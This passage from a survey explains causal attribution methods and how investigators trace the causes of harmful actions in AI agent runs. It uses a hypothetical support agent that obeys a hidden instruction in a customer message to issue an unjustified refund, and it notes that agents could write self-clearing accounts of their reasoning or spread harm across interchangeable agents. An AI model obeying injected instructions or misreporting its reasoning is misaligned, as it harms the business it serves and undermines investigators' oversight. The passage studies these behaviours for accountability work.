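Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, go a step further and tie the calculation to the individual case. For a set of variables Z, they measure how this person's outcome would change if Z took the values of a randomly chosen person while everything in this person's background stayed the same:

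effect(Z) = Y(u) − average over u′ of Y(u) under do(Z = Z(u′))

Here u is this person's background and u′ is the other person's. A variable's counterfactual Shapley value is the extra effect of adding it to Z, averaged over all orders of adding the variables one at a time. The values add up to the effect of replacing all the variables at once. Nobody observes u directly, so the calculation averages over every background that fits the facts.

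Lee and colleagues prove that these values have three properties:

- **Causal admissibility.** A variable scores zero if changing it could not have made a difference in any case that fits the observations.
- **Weak explanatory power.** Apart from exceptional models, a variable gets a non-zero score whenever any admissible method would give it one.
- **Normality.** If two models differ only in how abnormal a cause is, the score is higher where the cause is more abnormal, provided it pushes the outcome up.

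The researchers tested the method on coloured handwritten digits whose hue was strongly correlated with the digit. One classifier saw the colours, and the other saw only grey images, so hue could not affect it. Shapley values by conditioning gave both classifiers identical scores. Shapley values by intervention correctly gave hue a score of 0 for the grey classifier. But for the colour classifier, they gave hue a positive score even on images of the digit zero, which were white in this dataset and so had no hue to change. The counterfactual values were ranges, and for images of the digit zero the range always included a score of 0. A second experiment, on whether a person in a photograph has an open mouth, gives weaker support, because much of the evidence was that the counterfactual scores matched what the researchers expected.

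None of this separates Alice's gender from her credit if they are the only variables. Each gets a counterfactual score of −0.125 at both Bank 1 and Bank 2. Counterfactual scores always equal those from SHAP's intervening version when the features don't affect one another and chance plays no part. If "failed" is added as a third variable, gender gets −0.167 at Bank 1, and credit and "failed" get −0.042 each. A score can distinguish the banks only if its variables include a step where the banks differ.

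### Averaging over witness sets

Urbaniak and colleagues start from actual causes and make them graded. The Halpern–Pearl definition accepts a cause if *some* witness set reveals it, however contrived. Their score, Probabilistic Causal Impact, instead averages over witness sets, so one odd set among many counts for little. To score a fact such as Alice's gender, it repeats these steps many times:

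1. Draw background conditions at random.
2. Draw a suspect set that contains the fact, and a witness set to hold at its actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the suspects.
4. Run the model twice under the same background, once with the suspects at their actual values and once with the alternatives. Hold the witnesses fixed in both runs.
5. Score the pair. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

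The result is the average score multiplied by the chance that a randomly drawn suspect set contains the fact. The first run tests whether the actual facts were sufficient for the outcome, and the second tests whether they were necessary.

Urbaniak and colleagues try this on a version of Bank 1 that involves chance. Half of applicants are male, and half have good credit, independent of sex. The bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and refuses everyone it doesn't check. Men who fail the check still get a loan 5% of the time, and women who pass are refused 10% of the time. The chance of a loan is therefore 90% for men with good credit, 18% for women with good credit, 4.5% for men with bad credit and zero for women with bad credit.

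The table shows how much each method attributes Alice's refusal to her gender and her credit.

| Method | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Probabilistic Causal Impact, no witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| Probabilistic Causal Impact, "failed" as a possible witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

Only the last row puts gender first. Urbaniak and colleagues consider this the right order, because the bank probably never looked at her credit. They blame correlation for SHAP's order, as they did for the even split at the original Bank 1, but gender and credit are independent here too. SHAP puts credit first because, under this lending rule, bad credit lowers the chance of a loan more than being a woman does. The average chance is 28.1%, compared with 9% for women and 2.3% for applicants with bad credit. The gap between the two SHAP scores is half the difference between the 18% chance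 for women with good credit and the 4.5% chance for men with bad credit.

To see what the witness does, consider how often Alice would get the loan after each change.

| What changes | Nothing held | "Failed" held at its actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.5% | 71% |
| Credit | 18% | 0% |
| Both | 90% | 71% |

Most of the 71% comes from the 70% of cases in which the bank would check a man but not a woman. In those cases "failed" is actually no, and if it stays at no, Alice would get the loan as a man. The other 1% comes from cases in which she did fail a check but would have got the loan by chance as a man.

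Each cell has a weight of one sixth. Gender's score is the weighted sum of the four cells in the rows where gender changes, which is 0.394. Credit's score, calculated the same way, is 0.298. The published figures give the same ranking but are two thirds as large, because the worked calculation double-counts the chance of drawing a set that contains the fact. The paper's definition and algorithm count it once.

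### How much depends on the choices

The analyst chooses the weights, and the ranking depends on them. Urbaniak and colleagues hold "failed" fixed in half of the draws. If they did so in less than about 16% of draws, Alice's credit would come first again. If they changed only one fact at a time, her gender would score more than four times as high as her credit, instead of about a third higher. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that someone without a firm view on these choices has no principled default, and that a bad choice can change the ranking without any warning in the output. They recommend treating all the remaining variables as possible witnesses and checking whether rankings change with the size of the suspect sets.

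They also wrote the criteria that the methods had to meet. The new score meets all seven criteria for Alice and Bob, while SHAP fails two. SHAP gets the ranking for Alice wrong, and it gives gender the same size, 0.107, for both, although gender should matter more for Alice. These criteria are reasonable, but so is requiring that credit matter more for Bob, who probably failed a credit check, than for Alice, who probably never had one. The new score fails this requirement, giving credit 0.119 for Bob and 0.199 for Alice, while SHAP meets it with 0.343 and 0.174. Bob's new score for credit is low because his bad credit led to the refusal through the failed check, and holding that check fixed blocks this route.

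The same pattern appears in a larger synthetic test, where the score met all ten criteria. Urbaniak and colleagues had considered twelve, and they report the other two, which the score failed, separately as diagnostics. In another example, one variable affects the outcome only through a second, and they require the second to score higher. They concede that the opposite order would be equally principled.

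A positive score also doesn't establish that something was a cause. In one of their examples, a traveller has two enemies. One puts a weak poison in his canteen and the other empties it. In the case where he dies of thirst, the poison could not have killed him, yet the poisoner still scores 1/8, against 1/2 for the enemy who emptied the canteen. Urbaniak and colleagues explain that the 1/8 comes from averaging across cases in which the other enemy did nothing, and does not reflect any responsibility for the death.

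### Giving SHAP the missing step

Urbaniak and colleagues also add "failed" to SHAP as a third feature, because giving only one method access to it might seem unfair. Their function gives the average loan decision among applicants with a given gender, credit rating and value of "failed". Nobody with good credit fails the check, so the function has no value for that combination.

The version of plain SHAP that fills in each missing feature independently gives the impossible combination a weight of about 14%, so its scores are undefined for both applicants. Causal Shapley values avoid this problem for Alice and give 0.097 for gender, 0.176 for credit and 0.007 for "failed", so credit still ranks first. They are undefined for Bob because the calculation holds "failed" at yes, his actual value, while varying his credit.

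This result is weaker evidence against Shapley values than it looks. Probabilistic Causal Impact also runs the bank's procedure on the impossible combination whenever it changes an applicant's credit while holding "failed" at yes. It gets an answer because it uses the bank's equations, which still work when someone overrides a step. If Causal Shapley values used those equations, they would exist for both applicants. For an Alice whose "failed" is no, they would rank gender first, attributing 0.248 of the refusal to gender and 0.101 to credit. The credit-first ranking in the three-feature version therefore results from replacing the bank's procedure with averages of past decisions.

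### Scaling to larger models

An average can be estimated by sampling, which can stop at any time, whereas a search for every cause has to finish. Urbaniak and colleagues tested this on a model containing many copies of the story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks. In each copy, the method has to pick the thrower whose rock did the damage. With a limit of an hour per run, a brute-force search of all combinations ran out of time at 17 variables, while the sampling method reached between 73 and 145, depending on its settings.

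The paper's summaries are inconsistent about accuracy. In one, more than 85% of answers were correct with up to 60 variables, while in another the limit is 89. The appendix that describes the experiment gives a limit of 73 to 89 variables for the versions that use witnesses. With equal sampling, those versions averaged 94.1% correct, compared with 86.1% without witnesses.

Guessing would get half the answers right, since each copy has two candidates. Urbaniak and colleagues note that the copies are independent of one another and that adding witnesses never hides a cause. Both points make useful witness sets easy to find. In the worst case, where only one witness set reveals the cause, sampling is as slow as trying every set. Brute force is also a weak baseline, since the complete search by Strobel and colleagues finished problems with 28 variables, though on different models.

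Urbaniak and colleagues also applied the score to a working system that values houses, whose components were trained on millions of data points. This shows the computation is feasible, but nobody knows the correct attributions for that system. The method needs a full causal model, and users can't tell from the scores whether that model is wrong.

### Explanations as sufficient sets

An applicant might prefer a short statement of which facts were enough for a refusal. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition of this kind from Halpern's earlier work. It is relative to a set of contexts, meaning the background conditions that someone considers possible. A set of facts explains an outcome if it meets four conditions:

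1. Setting those facts produces the outcome in every context in the set.
2. Wherever the facts and the outcome both hold, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause.
3. No smaller set of facts would do.
4. The facts and the outcome hold together in at least one of the contexts.

The original Bank 1 involves no chance, and its four kinds of applicant can serve as the contexts. "She is female" explains Alice's refusal, because the bank refuses every woman and gender is an actual cause each time. "She has bad credit" does not explain it, because although bad credit also guarantees a refusal, it is not part of any actual cause in Alice's case and so fails the second condition.

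Chockler and Halpern prove that the second condition is sometimes redundant. The main requirements are that the variables don't affect one another and that they include everything the outcome directly depends on. A model of Bank 1 with only gender, credit and the decision meets these requirements. In that model, "she has bad credit" becomes a complete explanation of why the bank refused Alice, even though it never looked at her credit. Image methods rely on the same simplification.

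### Finding the pixels

The causal model for an image has one yes-or-no variable per pixel, which records whether the pixel is visible or masked with another value, such as a fixed colour. One more variable records whether the classifier still gives the original label. The pixels don't affect one another and no other variables lie between them and the label, so an explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when everything else is masked.

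Even a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so trying every set of them is impossible. ReX, a program that Chockler and colleagues described in 2024, finds an approximate answer. It divides the image into a few large blocks and tests which combinations of visible blocks keep the label. It uses the results to estimate each block's degree of responsibility, then divides the responsible blocks into smaller ones. It repeats this with different random divisions to build a map of responsibility over the pixels. Finally, it masks the whole image and reveals pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns. ReX only needs to run the classifier and doesn't need access to its gradients or internal layers.

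Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, extend ReX to distinguish several kinds of pixel set.

| Kind of set | What happens when the classifier runs |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | The label stays the same when all other pixels are masked |
| Necessary | The label changes when these pixels are masked |
| Complete | Both of the above |
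| 1-complete | Both, and the classifier is as confident in these pixels alone as in the whole image |

The differences can be large. ResNet50, a standard classifier, labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was sufficient for the label with a confidence of only 0.04, because no other label scored higher. A complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, higher than for the full photograph. With that set masked, the classifier labelled the image "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence took 82% of the image. The classifier labelled the additional pixels "washbasin" on their own, but adding them to the complete set lowered the confidence.

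In another photograph, a small set of pixels was sufficient for the label "ladybug". Revealing a few more pixels (10 according to the figure's caption, 20 according to the text) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The whole photograph was again labelled "ladybug". A sufficient set is therefore guaranteed to produce the label only when the rest of the picture is masked in one particular way. To address this, Kelly and Chockler also define sets that must keep the label under several kinds of masking, such as laying the pixels over other images.

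Their method takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 to find every kind of set. They tested it on three classifiers and three datasets and found that the classifiers had different patterns of sufficiency, necessity and completeness.

### Reading the map

A sufficient set, drawn as a bright patch on a dark image, can look just like a saliency map, such as when both highlight a ladybug's spots. The pixels in a sufficient set would produce the label by themselves, which one run of the classifier can check. Brightness on a gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to a pixel, and on a SHAP map it shows the pixel's share of the difference between this output and the average output. Neither implies that the bright pixels would be enough to produce the label.

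The dark pixels outside a sufficient set can still matter, because another set might also be sufficient, just as being female and having bad credit are each enough for Bank 1 to refuse someone. The washbasin's sufficient set shows how few pixels may be enough for the classifier to choose that label, but not what made it 60% confident. In ReX's responsibility map, by contrast, a pixel's brightness is an estimate of how few other changes would make it decisive.

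Pixels can be treated as independent causes in an image file, because editing one doesn't change the others, but this independence doesn't hold for the scene in the photograph. A ladybug without spots would differ in many pixels at once, and no ladybug looks like a few spots on a blank background. The results therefore describe how the classifier responds to masked images, with the same risk of unnatural inputs as in deletion tests.

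The model also has no variables for the network's internal layers. If the spots have already determined the label "ladybug" and a later layer then does not use the legs, a model with only pixels and a label cannot represent that step. If the legs are sufficient by themselves, they would still qualify as an explanation, just as Alice's unexamined credit does in the three-variable model of Bank 1.

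## Recording an agent's run as a history of causes and effects

A loan program or an image classifier takes one input and gives one output, whereas in an AI agent, a language model reads something, calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step, sometimes hundreds of times. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and observations from one run. When someone asks why an agent did something harmful, the harmful action is usually late in the trace, but its cause is often much earlier.

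David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that explaining an event always means giving some information about its causal history, meaning the events it depended on, the events those depended on, and so on. His example is a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car. Each of these has its own causes, and some may share a cause. For example, whatever made the driver reckless as a child may have led to both the drinking and the bald tyre. People who name different things as "the cause" may agree about this history and just be interested in different parts of it. An explanation can also say what the history does not include. If a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains the agent's presence by ruling out a plot.

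Feature attributions fit agents poorly because they start from a single input. When a support agent issues a refund, an attribution could score every word in the model's input at that moment. But some of those words, such as an order record, are there only because the agent looked them up earlier, and the scores don't explain why they are there. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) criticizes explanation methods in general for the same reason, since researchers designed most of them for single predictions.

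### One refund, drawn three ways

Suppose a support agent's run has five events:

1. A message arrives with an order number and, in text the customer has hidden, an instruction to approve a refund.
2. The agent looks up the order. The record says that it cost $80 and arrived on time.
3. The agent decides on a refund and writes "approve" in its notes.
4. It issues $80 through a payment tool.
5. It writes to the customer to confirm a refund of $80.

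Suppose also that we know how this agent works, which in practice we wouldn't:

- decision = refund if the message contains a hidden instruction or the record says the order was late, and refuse otherwise
- payment = issued if the decision is refund
- confirmation = sent if the decision is refund

A causal event history is a graph of the events in one run, with arrows from causes to effects. Many graphs of agent runs look like this, but their arrows mean different things.

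| What an arrow means | Arrows in this run |
|---|---|
| The second event came next | message → record → decision → payment → confirmation |
| The second event contains a value copied from the first | message → record (order number), record → payment (price), record → confirmation (price) |
| The second event would not have happened without the first | hidden instruction → decision, decision → payment, decision → confirmation |

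The agent would have approved the refund whatever the record contained, so the record didn't cause the decision, although ordering the events by time suggests that it did. The payment didn't cause the confirmation either, because the agent would have told the customer that the money was coming even if the payment had failed.

Tracking copied values does worse because it misses the hidden instruction's effect on the decision. An investigator who followed these arrows back from the payment would reach the message, but only because the message contained the order number. We could instead treat everything in the model's context, the text it receives at each step, as data flowing into that step. This adds the missing arrow along with every other possible one, because each step receives everything before it. Five events therefore give ten arrows.

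Only the counterfactual arrows represent causes. In a run where the message has no hidden instruction and the order really was late, the agent still looks up the order, approves the refund, pays and confirms. The arrows for time and copied values are therefore the same as before, but the counterfactual arrows change because the decision now depends on the record.

As with the loans, the answer also depends on the contrast. The record had no effect on whether the agent issued a refund, but it determined the amount. If someone asks why the customer got $80 and not $60, there should be an arrow from the record to the payment.

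Simple counterfactual arrows have two problems, which also arose in the bank examples. First, if the message contained the instruction and the order was also late, either would have been enough, so neither gets an arrow. Halpern's definition would make them jointly the cause. Second, Lewis and Halpern disagree about whether an event several arrows back caused the final outcome. Lewis counts everything on the chain as a cause, but under Halpern's definition, Bob's gender led to the credit check at Bank 1 without causing the refusal. Following the arrows therefore gives only possible causes, and each still needs checking against the final outcome. Lewis says that the claim about explanation doesn't rely on any particular theory of causation, so it could be combined with Halpern's.

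Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an agent might have issued the refund anyway by chance. Lewis allows for this by counting something as a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without it.

### Causal chains in logics and programs

Researchers had ways of finding causes in a sequence of actions well before language-model agents existed. One uses the situation calculus, a logic that represents a situation by the actions that led to it and has rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, use a definition by Batusov and Soutchanski that works backwards from an effect:

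1. Find the action that made the effect true, after which it stayed true.
2. Work out what had to hold just before that action, both for it to be possible and for it to have this effect.
3. Find the action that made those conditions true, and repeat until the beginning.

In one example, a driverless car drives to junction J and turns there. A hacker then corrupts its collision-avoidance system, and the car drives on to junction K and turns again. Turning with a corrupted system damages the car. The causal chain is the drive to J, the hack, the drive to K and the turn at K. The turn at J is not in the chain because it contributed nothing to the damage. A second attack by the hacker would also be outside the chain, because the system would already be corrupted.

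A link in this chain means that the earlier action supplied a condition for what came later. The damage could still have happened without that action, since a second hack would have had the same effect as the first. Khan and Soutchanski accept that their causes can be unnecessary in this way. Their definition handles preemption neatly, but it requires someone to write down the rules for every action. That is feasible for a payment tool, but nobody has such rules for what a language model will decide.

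*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) extends the approach to knowledge and goals. In its example, a rescue drone cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a thunderstorm, so a warning from its controller can help explain its route. Here too, the modeller supplies the rules for the drone's knowledge and goals.

In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) look for the steps that caused a security violation when several programs exchange messages. They stress the difference between breaking the rules and causing the harm. In the film *Flight*, for example, a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff failed to replace a part.

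Their method has two stages. It first finds a shortest opening part of the log that guarantees the violation, whatever happens afterwards. It then replaces steps with dummies that return arbitrary values, and removes as many steps as it can while the violation remains certain. Suppose a program must never send the number 1, and it runs these four steps:

x = 1; y = 2; z = 3; send(x)

The first stage keeps all four steps, and the second keeps only x = 1 and send(x).

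Some of the steps that the second stage removes are what Datta and colleagues call progress enablers, meaning the program needed a result from them to continue, but it didn't matter which result. In one example, a user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. All three lie, and an attacker gets the user's password. The user's program waits for three replies, but two lies are enough, so there are three separate causes, each involving a different pair of notaries. The order lookup in the refund run is similar if the agent had to wait for a record before deciding, because any reply would have led to a refund.

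The log in this approach orders steps by a relation that computer scientists call happens-before. One step comes before another if the same program ran it earlier, or if a message links the first to the second. This order shows only that the first step could have influenced the second. To identify causes, the method has to consider every possible run that contains the suspected steps, so it needs the programs' code. Datta and colleagues prove that it always finds a cause for a broad class of violations, though only for programs in a simple language without branches or loops. For a language model, an investigator can only sample the possible runs.

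### Event graphs for language-model agents

More recent work starts from the traces that agents already produce. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording typed events such as tool calls, memory writes and messages between agents. It notes that a log gives the order of these events, but that analysing which events depended on which requires a graph. A person or a program then has to add the arrows that represent those dependencies.

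*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) proposes that agents record the causal links between events as they run. Every event except the first has exactly one parent, which must have an earlier timestamp. When an agent hands a task to a subagent, the subagent builds its own tree, and the first agent attaches the finished tree where it made the request. Foldvik proves that trees built this way always form a valid whole, even if the run crashes partway through.

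Foldvik also shows that recording the arrows during the run is worthwhile because the same events in the same order can have different causal trees. If a message is followed by a lookup and then a decision, the lookup may have led to the decision, or the message may have led to both the lookup and the decision. We can't determine which from the timestamps.

Allowing each event only one parent is a serious restriction. Lewis's crash doesn't fit, because five causes converge on it, and neither would a refund that needed both a persuasive message and a mistaken record. Foldvik adopts the rule because an agent receives only the subagent's finished work and cannot tell which of the subagent's internal events influenced the agent's next action. Foldvik also distinguishes a well-formed tree from a correct one and leaves correctness to whoever decides how agents assign parents. Each arrow is therefore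 a claim by the agent or its developer, and it may be wrong.

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs the arrows from the log after a failure. It links consecutive actions by the same agent (61% of the arrows in the test graphs), messages between agents (27%), and actions that produce and use the same data (12%). It then follows all three types of arrow back from the error and ranks the steps it reaches by 17 features, such as how early a step came, how many arrows it has and whether its text contains "maybe".

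Wang's test used 550 synthetic failures, each with one planted bug. AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 that read the whole trace. In almost half of its mistakes, GPT-4 chose the step where the error appeared instead of the earlier step that caused it.

However, much of AgentTrace's success may come from where the bugs were. Its position features alone scored 87.3%, and Wang had planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3 of traces with 8 to 15 steps. Wang replies that early mistakes matter most in real systems too, because later steps build on them. This is plausible, but only tests on real traces could show how well the ranking works on them. The published formula also makes it hard to see what the position features pick up, because two of the four (a step's distance from the start and from the end of the trace) cancel out.

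Wang defines a root cause as the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error. This definition is counterfactual, and Wang checked that removing each planted bug did prevent the error. AgentTrace does not run this check, and its arrows show only order and possible influence. It got 28 cases wrong, and in 12 of them more than one step could plausibly have been the root cause. This ambiguity is likely to be common in real failures.

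*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs with explicitly causal arrows. The graphs separate anomalies, which look odd but did no harm, from errors, which contributed to the failure. A repeated tool call might be an anomaly, while overlooking one of the customer's conditions might be an error. One error can cause or amplify another, or contribute to the final failure. A program fills in the order of events, and a language model reads the trace and proposes the causal arrows.

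They tested this on 100 failed runs of web research, customer service and coding tasks. AI systems produced the reference graphs, and the researchers kept a graph only when two of the systems had no remaining objections to it. The best method scored 51.6 out of 100 when approximate matches counted and 20.5 when matches had to be exact. For arrows linking an error to one it caused, the exact-match score was 2.0, which is so low partly because an arrow can match only if both of its errors do. The reference graphs themselves scored 71.5 against graphs by human experts when approximate matches counted.

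Even perfect agreement would show only that the language model read the trace as the annotators did, because the annotators also inferred the causes from the text. Yang and colleagues also use a language model to estimate whether fixing each error would have prevented the failure, but nobody tested these estimates by fixing the errors.

The graphs may still help with repairs. The researchers had the agent retry its failed tasks with different hints. In customer service, the agent succeeded on 77.8% of tasks with a generic hint, 80.6% with a list of the causal errors, and 91.7% with a description of the final failure. In web research, the list of errors helped more than the description of the failure. These differences are tentative because there were only about 30 tasks of each type. A hint can also be useful even if it comes from a graph with incorrect arrows.

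### Causal chains that lead to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses causal chains to explain an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. Each arrow in a chain connects two quantities and corresponds to an action. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, by an amount that depends on the number of workers. More depots allow a larger army, which earns the reward by destroying more enemy units and buildings.

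If someone asks why the agent built a depot instead of barracks, the program compares the chains for the two actions. It outputs the explanation that more depots are more desirable at this point because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the graph by hand, and the program learned the equations from recorded play.

These chains start with the action and describe what it tends to lead to, whereas Lewis's histories would describe the earlier events that led the agent to choose it. The chains also model the game, not the agent. The agent was model-free, meaning it had learned which actions lead to reward without learning a separate model of how the game works. It may have built the depot for reasons that have little to do with the chain.

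The user study did not test this. Madumal and colleagues split 120 people into four groups of 30, showed them clips of the agent playing, and asked them to predict its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
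| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. People also found the causal chains more satisfying than the lists of variables, but their trust in the agent did not differ significantly. The study measured understanding, satisfaction and trust, not faithfulness. Better predictions are some evidence that the chains fit the agent's behaviour, but a good guide to StarCraft strategy might help people predict any competent player.

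A later paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began with 240 explanations that people wrote of an agent's behaviour. Many mentioned a future action that the current one would make possible, so the paper adds links in which one event enables another. For example, a storm might leave water that freezes and makes someone slip. The paper's study of 90 people again measured predictions and satisfaction.

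*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the causal graph from data, so nobody has to draw it by hand. The paper also tried building chains from attention weights alone, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. These chains contained many spurious links, including one in which the number of supply depots "naturally grows with time", although depots have to be built. Attention weights are therefore a poor substitute for causal arrows.

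### What a complete log leaves out

A complete log of what an agent received and wrote shows what was available to the model at each step, but not what the model used. For example, two support agents might get the same message about a late order, with a hidden instruction to approve a refund. The first agent obeys hidden instructions and ignores delivery dates, while the second ignores hidden instructions and refunds late orders. Both look up the order, write "approve", issue $80 and send the same confirmation. Their traces are identical, although the hidden instruction caused only the first agent's refund. This is the same problem as with the two banks, except that here even a record of the steps doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is inside the model.

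A log can also leave out the initial conditions. Khan and Soutchanski consider a case where the driverless car's system was already corrupted before its first drive. The same five actions then have a different causal chain, in which the turn at J damaged the car and the hack played no part. Someone who knows every action but not the car's original condition cannot tell which chain is right.

A trace can still show that something is wrong. Vineis and colleagues break an agent's task into requirements and compare what the agent acts on with the evidence in the trace. In the original refund run, the agent acts as though the customer is owed a refund, but the record shows that the order arrived on time. Their method should flag this mismatch, though it would not show that the hidden instruction was the cause. By "faithful" explanations, they mean explanations that match the trace, which is a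 weaker standard than being true of the process that produced the decision.

The method also counts the agent's own notes as evidence. If the agent had written "this customer qualifies for a refund", the requirement could count as "self grounded", a label for behaviour that matches the evidence. An agent could therefore make an unjustified refund look better by writing a justification for it.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It is a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, and it assumes that the agents under suspicion produce the record. So separate programs, which the agents cannot control, record every model call, tool call, message, memory write and delegation of a task. The entries are numbered, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. An agent's account of its own reasoning goes into the graph as an object with no causal arrows.

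An agent's explanation of its own decision may be unreliable. Models' explanations often omit what influenced them, as in Eftekharizadeh's experiment with planted hints, and an agent that expects an investigation could write an account that clears it. If "I approved the refund because the order was late" were entered in the graph as an arrow from the record to the decision, the graph would only repeat the agent's version of events.

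The rule seems too strict if it applies to everything an agent writes about its reasoning. Notes that an agent writes before acting become part of its context and may affect what it does next. For example, if the agent falsely writes that a customer qualifies for a refund, that note could cause it to issue the refund. It would be better to give the note causal arrows if a test supports them, but to give no weight to any claims the agent makes in it about causes.

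HANSARD's graph would also be unmanageable without pruning, because every word in a shared context could have affected every later action. Sardianos and colleagues divide the context into pieces by source, then look for likely influences using similar wording, as well as attention or attribution scores if the model's internals are accessible. These signals only help investigators decide which pieces to test. To support a causal claim, investigators must remove a piece and run the agent again.

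The design limits what investigators may claim from each level of evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A story based on correlations in the trace | Hypotheses only |
| A sealed log, shown to be complete for the channels it covers | A description of what was recorded |
| The same, plus counterfactual tests | A claim about causes |
| The same, plus independent records from separate organisations | A claim that names a responsible party |

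HANSARD also addresses a form of overdetermination that Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. A harmful act can be spread across interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Let v(S) be how much the probability of harm falls when investigators remove the agents in S, and let A be the set of all agents. The design then calculates

ρ = ( v(A) − Σ v({a}) ) / v(A)

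where the sum runs over the individual agents. Suppose two agents could each issue a fraudulent refund, and either would do so if the other didn't. Removing one has no effect and removing both prevents the refund, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If the refund instead needed both agents, removing either would prevent it, and ρ = (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 shows that the combination mattered even though no single agent was a but-for cause. It isn't proof of bad intent, because engineers often add interchangeable agents as backups.

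Nobody has yet built HANSARD as a complete system, and Sardianos and colleagues don't know whether it would be affordable at scale. It can miss influences that travel through channels it doesn't record. Its causal claims also depend on being able to rerun the same model under the same conditions. This may be impossible if a company offers a model only through an online service and changes it without notice. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should make no causal claim in that case.

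## Re-running an agent to test a claimed cause

The two support agents with identical traces are easy to tell apart if someone can replay them. Replay means restoring an agent to an earlier point in a run and continuing from there, with or without a change. In this case, an investigator restores each agent to the moment before its decision, deletes the hidden instruction from the customer's message, and lets the agent continue. The agent that obeys hidden instructions now refuses the refund, while the one that refunds late orders still grants it. Replay takes far more resources than reading the trace, so it helps to know how well reading works.

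### Naming the decisive step from a transcript

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, collects failed runs by groups of agents and marks the decisive step in each, which, like Wang's root cause, is the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The tested models read only the transcript, and the best of them identified the right step about 14% of the time, as Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay*. *AgenTracer* (2025) used replay and planted faults to label failed runs, then trained a small model on those labels. That model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

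Liu, Xi and colleagues released a much larger successor, *Who&When Pro*, in July 2026. They took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to some step, inserted a single error there and let the agent continue. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so each label is based on an intervention rather than someone's reading of the transcript. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent systems and covers 18 kinds of error.

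Scores on these runs are much higher. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) calls attribution "nearly saturated" on the single-agent runs and excludes them from its tests. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave three off-the-shelf models 311 runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

But inserted errors are easy to recognise. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately. It found the error in every ALFAgent run and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by a second system. It couldn't detect contradictions between steps, so it must have relied on how the inserted errors were worded.

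In 310 of ALFAgent's 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning also gives away the inserted error by stopping right after it, a result of how the benchmark resumes the run. Two small language models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The off-the-shelf models lost at most 9 points, so they probably weren't relying on this cue.

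A high score on inserted errors may therefore not carry over to natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds, a classifier given only the words of the current step found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two kinds of error also involve different tasks, which may account for much of the classifier's drop.

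Many natural failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and shop customers. They searched each run for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained one. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible.

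By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. As a result, a rule that always picks the last step, without using the run's content, is right 67 to 96% of the time on Naagarajan and Streif's data. The same rule does little better than chance on failures where replay can confirm a decisive step.

### Redrawing one step

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, tests steps by running the agent again. It treats a run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's state is everything it has received so far, and the agent samples an action from the probabilities its language model assigns. A tool returns a result, and the action and result are added to the state for the next step. At the end, a scoring function rates the outcome, for example 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if it didn't.

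Shah defines five interventions on a step. The examples are for the original refund run, where the order arrived on time.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
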